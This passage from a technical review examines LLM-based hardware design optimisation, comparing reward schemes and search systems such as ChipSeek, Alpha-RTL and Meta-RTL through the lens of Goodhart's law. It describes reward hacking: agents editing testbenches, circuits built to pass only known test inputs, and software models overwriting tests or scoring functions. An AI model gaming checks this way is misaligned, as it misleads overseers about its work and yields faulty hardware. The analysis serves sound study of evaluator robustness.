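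On RTLLM, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, Ping and colleagues compared COEVO with three other systems, including *EvolVE*. They measured the designs with Yosys and OpenSTA, an open-source timing and power tool. COEVO had the lowest product of area, delay and power on 37 of 49 designs and tied for the lowest on six. So despite their objection to single numbers, they used one to compare the finished designs. Their floating-point multiplier shows what this can hide:

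| Version | Area (µm²) | Delay (ns) | Power (µW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5,980 | 2.32 | 65,900 |
| *EvolVE* | 4,846 | 2.07 | 41,300 |
| COEVO | 4,235 | 3.47 | 23,900 |

COEVO's version has the lowest product, but it is 50% slower than the reference. EvolVE's version is better than the reference on all three measures, so it would be the better choice for a chip that needs the reference's speed.

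Ping and colleagues also tested a version of COEVO that separates correct from incorrect designs and ranks the correct ones by a weighted sum. Wins fell from 37 to 26, the largest drop in their tests. Because this version changes two things at once, the result doesn't show whether the faulty designs or the separate measures matter more. Removing the minimum correctness requirement reduced wins to 32 and the number of tasks with a correct final design from 48 to 45.

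*HYPERHEURIST* (Ahir, Bhat and Doboli, 2026) takes the opposite position. Its system finishes searching for correct designs before optimising any of them, because optimising partly correct designs "repeatedly produced misleading results" in the paper's experiments. The paper gives no figures for those experiments, and its benchmark has only eight small tasks. No candidate for the traffic-light task passed simulation, so the system had nothing to optimise.

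The better approach probably depends on the mistake. Correcting a wrong transition in a state machine may require hardly any extra hardware, so the design stays efficient after the repair. By contrast, the faulty zero counter is small only because it lacks necessary logic, and adding that logic removes the advantage. COEVO could keep the faulty counter until the last generation, and would drop it then only if a test case exposed the fault.

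### Correct designs that get worse first

A correct design that looks unpromising can also lead to a better one. *Meta-RTL* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two loops. In the inner loop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rewrites circuits. In the outer loop, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the program that runs the inner loop, including its prompts, memory and rules for which designs to keep.

Meta-RTL scores a finished circuit by

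$$q = 0.5\,g_{\text{WNS}} + 0.35\,g_{\text{TNS}} + 0.15\,g_{\text{area}} - 0.5 \times [\text{area grew by more than } 10\%].$$

Each $g$ is a fractional improvement over the original design. WNS is the worst negative slack, and TNS is the total negative slack over every point where a signal arrives late. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The penalty makes this weighted sum work almost like a pass/fail test. A rewrite that reduces both timing violations by 30% scores 0.24 if it increases the area by 9%. If it increases the area by 11%, it scores −0.26, which is below the original's score of 0.

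In one of the test circuits, a controller, the model found a new way to number the states that shortened the slowest path from eight levels of logic to five. But the new numbering made the circuit 14.2% larger, enough to trigger the penalty. A search that continued only from the best-scoring design would have abandoned this one. The evolved program kept the design because it was faster than the alternatives, and later simplified its output logic. The result was 8.2% smaller than the original, and its worst timing violation was 18.4% smaller.

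When Xiong and colleagues ran the program without this memory of non-dominated designs, the average score on ten new circuits fell from 0.266 to 0.189. Nearly half of the drop came from a single circuit, but on eight of the other nine, scores either fell or stayed the same to three decimal places.

### Keeping the search away from its evaluator

For a model that can rewrite its own search program, weakening a check might be easier than improving a circuit. Meta-RTL prevents this by running the search programs in isolation from the evaluator. The programs can request synthesis, timing analysis and equivalence checks, but they can't change the clock, the checks, the scoring formula or the limit of 50 evaluations per circuit.

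The outer loop produced 16 search programs, and Xiong and colleagues chose the one with the highest average score on 20 circuits. Picking the best of 16 favours programs that happen to suit those circuits, so they also tested the chosen program on ten circuits not used in the selection. Both evaluations used Design Compiler for synthesis and JasperGold, a Cadence tool, for equivalence checking.

| System | Score on the 20 development circuits | Score on the 10 new circuits |
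|---|---|---|
| Meta-RTL | 0.263 | 0.266 |
| Dr. RTL | 0.187 | 0.139 |
| RTLScout, code changes only | 0.151 | not tested |

On the new circuits, Meta-RTL's designs had 12.6% less total area than Dr. RTL's, and the sum of their worst timing violations was 20.5% smaller. Its lead doesn't appear to come from fitting the development circuits. But Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are needed to show how much the results vary.

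Isolation protects the evaluator from tampering, but it doesn't make the measurements more realistic. Meta-RTL's isolated evaluator applies an unrealistic 0.1 ns clock target to every design, the same target used in some of the RTL-OPT tests.

Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. Bhadra warns that an agent on a tight budget has an incentive to edit the testbench instead of the circuit. Agents in Bhadra's benchmark can therefore write to only one design file, and any change to the tests or timing constraints disqualifies them. They were also supposed to be unable to read the tests, but Bhadra later found that nothing had enforced this in the published runs. An agent that can read the test inputs can pass without editing the testbench by writing a circuit that works only for those inputs.

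Zhou and colleagues plan stricter protection for CLOSER-Bench. A hidden verifier will rebuild each design with clean copies of the scripts, then test it with private inputs, under different operating conditions and with different starting points for the layout. This guards against edited scripts and circuits that work only in the published setting.

Private tests would be useful for some of *PRISM*'s results too. *PRISM* accepts a rewrite if the simulated outputs match those of the original design on the testbench. One of its prompts is to narrow internal signals where the testbench's behaviour shows this to be safe, which can lead the model to remove bits that the circuit needs but the testbench never uses.

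Two of the results look suspicious for this reason. The area of a Johnson counter, a ring of registers that pass a bit along, fell from 340.48 to 85.12 square micrometres, exactly a quarter of the original. In Ping and colleagues' tests with the same cell library, the original also measured 340.48, and none of the four systems made it smaller. *PRISM*'s 16-bit adder, at 32.91 square micrometres, is smaller than the benchmark's original 8-bit adder, at 34.05. Both circuits may have lost some bits, although a different width setting during synthesis could also explain the figures. An equivalence check against the originals would show whether bits were lost.

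## When the scores become training rewards

The searches described so far change the prompts but not the language model. If a search generates a hundred circuits and keeps the best, the next circuit the model writes from the original prompt is no more likely to be good than the first. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model so that it writes high-scoring circuits more often.

Most systems that do this use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same task, and each reward $R_i$ becomes an advantage:

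$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight circuits for a task, and three pass (reward 1) while five fail (reward 0). The passing circuits get an advantage of 1.29 and the failing ones −0.77. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if one circuit is six times as large as another.

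Training can produce working circuits when selection alone can't. *Alpha-RTL* reports a test on part of the XuanTie C910, an open-source processor. In 3,200 attempts, an unchanged model with 8 billion parameters never produced a working circuit. When the model was trained during the same number of attempts, its best circuit had a 13% lower area-delay product than the original. Adding earlier designs to the prompts raised the reduction to 45%. But each figure comes from a single run, and a more conventional training method without earlier designs in the prompts also produced no working circuit.

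### Rewards for function only

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VeriReason*, use the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 2.0 & \text{if the circuit passes its testbench,}\\ 0.1 + s & \text{if it only compiles,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the code's structure resembles a reference design. A circuit that fails can therefore earn up to 1.1, more than half the reward for passing. The similarity score pulls failing circuits towards the reference's structure, even if that structure is wasteful. Once a circuit passes, its structure no longer affects the reward.

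Wang and colleagues generate their testbenches automatically, with at least 100 test inputs per task, some aimed at particular requirements and others random. They check that each testbench accepts a known good design and rejects a known bad one.

Zhu and colleagues train CodeV-R1 with a reward of 1 if the answer has the right format and its circuit matches the reference in their extensive random simulation, and 0 otherwise. Yosys finds the reference's inputs, clock and resets, and a fixed procedure, rather than a language model, generates the rest of the tests. A faulty circuit still earns the full reward if the simulation doesn't expose the fault.

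Both systems produced more working circuits after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on example answers, which raised its pass@1 on VerilogEval's human-written tasks from 23.9% to 43.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 47.9%. For CodeV-R1, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on RTLLM from 57.4% to 72.9%. Neither paper reports area, delay or power, and improving them would not increase either reward.

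Other researchers obtain the functional reward less directly. *VERIRL* (2025) describes a reward model trained on simulation pass rates to predict which of two programs is better. *Insights from Verification* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to change a testbench's expected results to match the reference design's actual output. This ensures that the reference design passes the testbench, but any mistake in the reference then counts as correct, and training rewards the model being trained for repeating it.

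### ChipSeek's staged reward

*ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards for hardware quality. An answer can earn separate rewards for its format, syntax, function, synthesis and PPA (power, performance and area). A circuit must compile to reach the testbench, and pass the testbench to reach synthesis. If it passes every stage, its power, delay and area rewards are each the reference design's value divided by the circuit's, so halving the area doubles the area reward.

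Training calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages together, so the large PPA rewards don't outweigh the others. The weights for format, syntax and synthesis shrink as the model gets better at them. If 90% of its circuits compile, for example, the syntax weight moves towards 0.1. Each prompt also includes a priority, such as small area, which sets the weights for power, delay and area.

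GPT-5 wrote the training testbenches, with instructions to use at least ten test cases. Ten cases may be enough for a small circuit if the inputs are well chosen, but ten random inputs would almost never expose the faulty zero counter.

Chen and colleagues retrained the model with one reward removed at a time to find out what each reward contributes. They compare designs by power × delay × area relative to RTLLM's reference, where lower is better.

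| Reward removed | pass@1 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.81 |
| Format | 61.4% | 0.89 |
| Syntax | 70.9% | 0.83 |
| Function | 57.1% | 1.37 |
| Synthesis | 71.1% | 0.86 |
| PPA | 70.0% | 1.91 |

The last row is the most direct evidence of what a function-only reward leaves out. Without the PPA reward, the model passes almost as many tests, but its circuits are more than twice as bad on the PPA measure. In this experiment, rewarding hardware quality did not reduce correctness.

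The full training process began with example answers and continued with reinforcement learning. It had these effects on four models:

| Model | pass@5: original, examples, reinforcement | Relative cost: original, examples, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 34.1%, 62.3%, 77.3% | 0.94, 1.47, 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 50.1%, 64.0%, 75.0% | 2.65, 1.51, 0.84 |
| CodeQwen | 33.8%, 69.1%, 72.7% | 2.56, 1.42, 0.82 |
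| Qwen2.5-Coder | 53.1%, 68.5%, 84.1% | 1.04, 1.31, 0.88 |

Learning from examples lowered the average hardware quality of two models' circuits. But the averages cover only solved tasks, and CodeLlama solved many more after this step, so its decline may come from a harder mix of tasks. A harder mix can't explain the improvement from reinforcement learning, which raised average quality for all four models while they solved still more tasks.

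In tests by Takeshita and colleagues, training on a single reward that combines PPA was no better than leaving PPA out, as measured by how well a set of generated circuits covered different trade-offs. They trained VeriReason's and CodeV-R1's models with a reward similar to ChipSeek's. Their own method, which rewards each new circuit for extending the Pareto front, beat the single reward by 14.4 percentage points on this measure and the models without PPA training by 13.3.

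### ChipSeek's circuits in another synthesis tool

ChipSeek's training used Yosys and the layout software OpenROAD, and so did most of its evaluation. Chen and colleagues also measured the circuits with Design Compiler:

| Model | Relative cost with Yosys | Relative cost with Design Compiler |
|---|---|---|
| RTLCoder | 2.43 | 0.97 |
| CodeV | 2.53 | 1.78 |
| OriGen | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
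| ChipSeek | 0.76 | 0.81 |

When Design Compiler replaces Yosys, ChipSeek's advantage over the reference falls only from 24% to 19%, but its advantage over the other models shrinks much more. OriGen's circuits score 1.9 times as high as ChipSeek's with Yosys, where higher is worse, but only 1.2 times as high with Design Compiler. The commercial tool therefore removes much of the waste that ChipSeek learned to avoid.

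A barrel shifter, which shifts a number by a chosen distance in one step, shows how this can happen. The reference design uses 24 separate selector modules and has an area of 44.688 square micrometres. ChipSeek's version uses three ordinary shift expressions and has an area of 39.368 square micrometres. Seven of the reference's selectors choose between a signal and a constant 0, which needs only an AND gate. A synthesis tool can replace those selectors with AND gates if it optimises across module boundaries. But the reference's area is exactly 24 × 1.862, which suggests that the tool built 24 identical selectors. ChipSeek's saving here therefore probably depends on whether that optimisation was turned off.

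### What Alpha-RTL's reward pays for

*Alpha-RTL* trains a model afresh for each circuit it optimises. Its reward is

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{syntax}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{function}} + 10\,\frac{M_{\text{ref}}}{M},$$

where $M$ is the circuit's area × delay × power and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's. For the C910 unit, $M$ leaves out power. Evaluation stops at the first failure, so only circuits that pass the tests can earn the third term.

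| Circuit | Reward |
|---|---|
| Compiles but fails the tests | 0.1 |
| Passes, with twice the reference's cost | 6.1 |
| Passes, with the same cost | 11.1 |
| Passes, with half the cost | 21.1 |
| Passes, with a tenth of the cost | 101.1 |

A design with half the reference's cost scores 10 points more than one that matches it, which is ten times what the function term adds for passing the tests. Halving the cost again adds 20 more points, and the reward has no upper limit.

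These weights make any gap in the tests valuable. Suppose a model can halve the cost by leaving out a function, and the tests catch a share $p$ of such circuits. The faulty circuits earn more on average than a correct copy of the reference if

$$21.1\,(1-p) + 0.1\,p > 11.1,$$

which holds whenever $p$ is below 48%. If the omission cuts the cost to a tenth, it pays off on average even when the tests catch 89% of the faulty circuits.

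Takeshita and colleagues limit this incentive by giving 1 point for passing and at most 3 for hardware quality. The first circuit for a task earns 2 points if it matches the reference, 3 if it halves the cost and 4 if it cuts the cost to a tenth. The break-even points for the last two are then 33% and 50%. The cap doesn't remove the incentive, but it stops a very small faulty circuit from earning a huge reward.

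The average also understates the risk in *Alpha-RTL*'s system, which returns only the highest-scoring of about 1,600 candidates for each RTLLM design. A single faulty circuit that passes the checks can score highest and be returned, and the system can put it into later prompts as a starting point.

### How Alpha-RTL checks function and what it gained

For RTLLM, the system relies on the benchmark's own testbenches, several of which missed most of the faults in Bhadra's audit. For the C910 unit, it compares each candidate with the original on about 1,050 inputs, including 800 random ones and many boundary cases. The unit takes two 24-bit numbers and a mode bit, so it has 563 trillion possible inputs. *Alpha-RTL* describes a pass as a claim of functional equivalence, but lists the lack of a formal check among its limitations. The unit has no registers, so a formal check should be relatively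 easy.

The reported cost reduction averaged 65.1% (geometric mean) on the 44 RTLLM designs that all the compared systems completed, versus 26.1% for the best earlier system. That system used a different language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Six designs with less than a tenth of the reference's cost raise the average. Without them, the reduction would be about 51%, versus 27% for the earlier system on the same designs.

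For the C910 unit, the best run reduced the area from 1,553 to 1,051 square micrometres and the delay from 2,191 to 1,315 picoseconds, which lowered the area-delay product by 59.4%. The average best reward over four runs corresponds to a reduction of about 52%.

### Using the same tools for rewards and grades

If one tool both rewards a model and grades it, the grade can't reveal whether the model has learned to make good circuits or to suit that tool. The systems differ in how far they separate the two:

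| System | Source of the reward | Source of the final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Simulation with generated testbenches | VerilogEval's tests |
| Zhu and colleagues | Random simulation against a reference | VerilogEval's and RTLLM's tests |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5's testbenches, Yosys and OpenROAD | RTLLM's tests and the same tools, plus Design Compiler |
| *Alpha-RTL* | RTLLM's tests, Yosys and OpenSTA | The same tests and tools |

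None of the four papers reports a formal equivalence check of its generated circuits. *Alpha-RTL* also doesn't separate evaluation from training, because its final results are the cost ratios that served as training rewards. It does compare its measurements of the reference designs with published ones, and the median difference was 0.6% for area, 8.2% for delay and 31.3% for power. This comparison tests the measurement set-up on human-written circuits, but not on circuits the model optimised for that set-up.

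In *AutoC2V*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to translate C++ programs into Verilog for FPGAs, and they measure hardware quality differently for the training reward and the final grade. During training, a second model predicts each circuit's latency and resource use, and circuits that fail the functional checks get no reward. The final grade comes from simulation and from real synthesis with Vivado, a commercial FPGA tool, so a circuit that only misled the predictor would not score better. But the predictor's training data also came from real synthesis with tools of the same family, so the result doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to another company's tools.

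### Observed and possible exploitation

Researchers have observed models exploiting their rewards in software. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites cases in which models overwrote tests, replaced scoring functions or ended programs early to get a passing score. It also reports a subtler failure in reasoning tasks, where models met the checker's criteria without doing the intended reasoning. In *SimHack* (2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found that the point at which such behaviour becomes dominant varies considerably between repeated runs of the same training, so its absence from one run is weak evidence that it will be absent from the next.

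No one appears to have documented a model that writes hardware designs learning to exploit its reward, but some published results are odd enough to be worth checking.

*Alpha-RTL* reports an 8-bit adder with 1.4% of the reference's cost. The listed reference cost is 440, so the adder's would be about 6, less than the 10 listed for a 3-bit comparator. An adder that ignored carries would have a much lower cost than a correct one, and RTLLM's testbench might accept it, since that testbench missed the only fault Bhadra tried on this adder. A measurement error is also possible, because the timing tool reported a delay of zero for a few designs.

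ChipSeek's 64-bit pipelined adder reportedly has a delay of 0.15 ns, compared with 0.75 ns for the reference, and 65% less area. But Chen and colleagues list a delay of 0.35 ns for ChipSeek's ordinary 8-bit adder. Splitting the 64-bit addition into steps short enough for 0.15 ns would need many more registers, which would add area. The timing analysis may have covered only paths between registers and missed an adder placed between the inputs and the first register. In that case, the reward would favour designs that put logic on paths the tool doesn't measure.

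The best C910 design has a different problem in its printed code. Six helper modules detect which groups of bits contain a 1, but the code leaves their outputs unconnected and reads the results through hierarchical names, which refer to signals inside another module. Simulators accept such names, but synthesis tools often don't support them. If Yosys treated the names as unconnected wires, it would have left out the logic that produces the signals, and part of the 59.4% saving would not be real. Simulating the synthesised gates, or proving them equivalent to the original unit, would show whether this happened.

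## How far Goodhart's law describes the gap

Goodhart's law comes from economics. In July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart presented a paper on monetary policy at a conference in Sydney, and *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists it as the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was worried about governments trying to steer the economy by controlling the amount of money in it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* cites research finding that, in several developed countries, the measure of money a country targeted related to the rest of the economy differently from the measures it left alone.

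The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, dates from the 1990s. It is broader than Goodhart's own wording, since it seems to apply to every measure that anyone aims for. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when pressure is put on it for control purposes. Because his version ties the collapse to pressure, it is easier to test on circuits.

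Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that several often occur together.

### Regressional: selecting for luck

If a proxy contains random error, the highest-scoring candidate probably has a favourable error as well as high quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

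The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the true quality $G$ of a model's designs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the measured quality is $M = G + Z$, where $Z$ is an independent error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 1.41\sigma$. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured lead is

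$$1.77 \times 1.41\sigma \approx 2.5\sigma.$$

A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the true quality to expect from a measured score $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \big(m - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

The two variances are equal here, so the fraction is one half and the winner's true lead is about $1.25\sigma$. For example, if the true delays and the estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1 ns, the selected design looks 0.25 ns faster than average but is actually only 0.125 ns faster.

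| Candidates | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | True lead if the measure had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46σ | 0.73σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 2.50σ | 1.25σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.55σ | 1.77σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,600 | 4.77σ | 2.39σ | 3.37σ |

The last row is roughly the number of candidates that *Alpha-RTL* tries for each RTLLM design. Half of the measured lead is luck in every row, but the true lead keeps growing. Error of this kind makes selection less efficient but never harmful. Choosing from 100 designs with the noisy measure is about as good as choosing from 16 with a perfect one.

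*Embedded Agency* describes this as apparently the easiest kind of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much of a design's lead to discount. Discounting removes the bias from the forecast, but it changes which design ranks first only if some estimates are noisier than others.

Logic depth is a good hardware example. Jiang, Yan and Sapatnekar found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and delay in versions of one multiplier, close to the 0.71 between measured and true quality in the calculation. Logic depth doesn't fit the calculation exactly, because its errors are partly systematic. For instance, it always underrates the delay of a gate that drives many others.

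### Extremal: designs outside the usual range

A relationship that holds for ordinary designs may fail for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle, so its readings track wind damage well on most days but badly in the worst storms.

A smaller area usually means less waste in circuit designs that pass a testbench, but the very smallest of these designs may be small because they are missing a function.

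A made-up example shows how this can turn selection from helpful to harmful. Suppose a working circuit is worth 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the score measures this exactly. One circuit in 100, however, lacks a function, passes the tests anyway and gets the top score because it is so small. It is worth nothing. The winner among $n$ candidates works only if all $n$ do, so its expected value is

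$$0.99^{\,n} \times (10 + \text{lead of the best of } n).$$

This is 9.9 for a single candidate and 10.6 for the best of four. It drops to 10.0 for the best of 16 and to 4.6 for the best of 100, while the winning score keeps going up.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does damage. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. The strong version is more likely when errors have long tails, meaning that huge ones are not vanishingly rare. A missing function that the tests overlook is an error of this sort.

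No one has confirmed a published case. The 8-bit adder from *Alpha-RTL* and the Johnson counter from *PRISM* would both qualify if they turned out to lack logic. The image-processing circuit from *EvolVE*, whose area fell while its power rose, is a milder candidate. But its area fell by only 6%, which is not extreme, so ordinary imperfect correlation explains the result just as well.

### Causal: changing the score without changing the chip

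A proxy and a goal can move together because something else drives both. Changing the proxy directly then leaves the goal unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which does not improve learning.

Rewriting code for Yosys can work in a similar way. A circuit with fewer cells in Yosys usually has a smaller area in Design Compiler, because both depend on how much logic the design needs. But if a language model makes a simplification that Design Compiler would have made by itself, as often happened in CktEvo, only the Yosys figure improves. Of the four kinds, this one is the best documented in model-written hardware.

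People can do it too, as Bhadra did by excluding some faults from the testbench scores.

### Adversarial: an agent with other goals

The relationship can also collapse because another agent exploits it. Manheim and Garrabrant put the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Reinforcement learning is similar, since training reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward.

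A model that set out to fool a testbench or a timing tool would be a clear hardware case of adversarial Goodhart. No such case appears to be on record for a model that writes RTL, although models have overwritten tests in software tasks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an older experiment with physical circuits, in which an evolutionary search for an oscillator instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The output signal no longer showed that the circuit could oscillate by itself. Evolution has no goals of its own, so causal Goodhart is a better label.

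### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues define precisely when a proxy leaves room for this kind of failure. A policy is a rule for behaving, and for a language model it amounts to the probabilities with which it writes different circuits. If $J$ is the average reward that a policy earns, the proxy and the true reward are hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

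$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic isn't safe, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

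When judging single circuits, a perfect pass/fail test never rates a broken design above a working one, though it can't distinguish a compact design from a bulky one. When comparing models, it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a compact working circuit is worth 10, a bulky working one 5 and a broken one 0. A model that always writes bulky circuits and passes 90% of the time has an average value of 4.5, while a model that always writes compact ones and passes 80% of the time has an average value of 8.

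Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can mix behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases where one of the rewards is constant. Nearly every practical hardware score is therefore hackable, meaning that some change would raise the score while making the hardware worse, though a given search may never make that change.

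*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition of hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Under the 2024 definition, a circuit that delivers half the promised saving doesn't count as hacking, because it is still better than the original.

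### Sacrificing what the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why optimising a score that covers only some goals can do harm even when the score measures those goals perfectly. In their model, a person cares about several attributes that compete for a limited resource, and a robot optimises only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by moving resources from a missing attribute to one the score includes.

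In one example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the squares of four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the person wants the sum of the attributes to be as large as possible. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the robot's score counts only the two that start at 1. As the robot shifts resources evenly to these from the other two, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14, when the counted attributes are 7.07 each and the others are 0. More damage would be possible if the attributes could go below 0. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the attributes left out of the score can fall far enough and no attribute can reach an extreme value while overall value stays high.

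Area, speed and power trade off against each other in a similar way, but only once a circuit contains little waste. In *EvolVE*, optimizing a Huffman coder for speed made the circuit larger, but optimizing it for area did not make it slower, because the original had waste to remove.

An engineer can protect an attribute missing from the score by setting a pass/fail limit, which corresponds to raising the attribute's lowest possible value in the model. The theorem then predicts that a strong search will push the attribute to that limit. For example, an area search with a 10 ns clock limit should tend towards circuits with almost no timing slack. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can avoid the loss by changing the robot's score at intervals as the state of the world changes.

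### Scores that rise while quality falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of increasing optimisation pressure on chatbot answers rather than circuits. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its preferences as proxies. They then optimised answers against the proxies, either by keeping the best of $n$ or by reinforcement learning.

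They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For the best of $n$ it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

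The best-of-16 calculation shows that independent normal errors can't produce the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true at ordinary lengths, and then reward answers that are far too long. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. The numbers are mostly of historical interest, because the language models were from the GPT-3 generation and the gold score also came from a model.

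Later work shows that the fall is common but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small artificial worlds with randomly generated rewards and proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell as optimization pressure rose. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) cites research on selection that found four possible patterns, which are steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. Wahi also reports that a prompt change in a production system raised an automatic judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects.

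Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the useful amount of pressure to the amount of data behind the proxy. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons between answers, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. With $p = 0.01$, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to $3.3\sigma$, and a million raise the limit only to $4.5\sigma$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling.

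These results concern reward models trained on preferences, whereas an area figure from Yosys isn't learned from examples. They apply more closely to trained predictors of hardware quality, such as the one in AutoC2V. But fixed checks such as testbenches also have a weakness, because they cover only a narrow part of the goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that programmatic checks such as unit tests have this limitation, though people often assume they are robust.

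### Hardware results against the stricter claim

Claude's PID controller has 5.7 times the reference's area, but this is not a case of Goodhart's law. Susan and colleagues asked for a circuit that behaved correctly. The checks didn't measure area, so they favoured neither small circuits nor large ones. Optimisation would explain the extra area only if circuits got worse as training or selection for passing became more intense.

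Comparisons between models show no sign of this. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the models that solved more tasks generally also had higher hardware scores. The evidence is weak, though, because failed designs count as zero in those scores, and the models differ in many ways besides how hard they were trained to pass tests.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with ChipSeek comes closer to fitting Goodhart's law. After learning from examples, their four models wrote circuits with PPA scores 1.31 to 1.51 times the reference's, where lower is better. A reinforcement learning run without the PPA reward ended at 1.91. If that run started in the same range, training for correct function may have made working circuits less efficient, though the score could also have risen because the model solved a harder mix of tasks.

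When hardware quality is the target, the test is whether gains on the proxy survive an independent measurement. Gains measured in Yosys often shrink in a commercial tool, which fits the weaker claim that a proxy overstates progress. *EvolVE*'s image-processing circuit fits the stronger claim that the target can get worse as the proxy improves, because its power got worse while its proxy score improved. But this is only one comparison between a starting point and an end point. Gao and colleagues could identify a peak because they measured many levels of optimization pressure, which none of the hardware studies described here has done.

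Other results count against Goodhart's law as an explanation. ChipSeek's circuits kept most of their advantage over the reference designs when synthesized with Design Compiler. Meta-RTL's search program, the best of 16, did as well on new circuits as on those used to choose it, so luck probably played little part in its selection.

### A selected gain that disappeared

NVIDIA researchers Seyoum and Mittur (2026) measured a case where selection misled them, in hardware verification rather than circuit design. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, they tried to improve a language model's harness, the software that runs the model's tools, controls what it reads and sets when it must answer. The model had to find the cause of a failure in a hardware project, and a second language model rewrote the harness after seeing the results.

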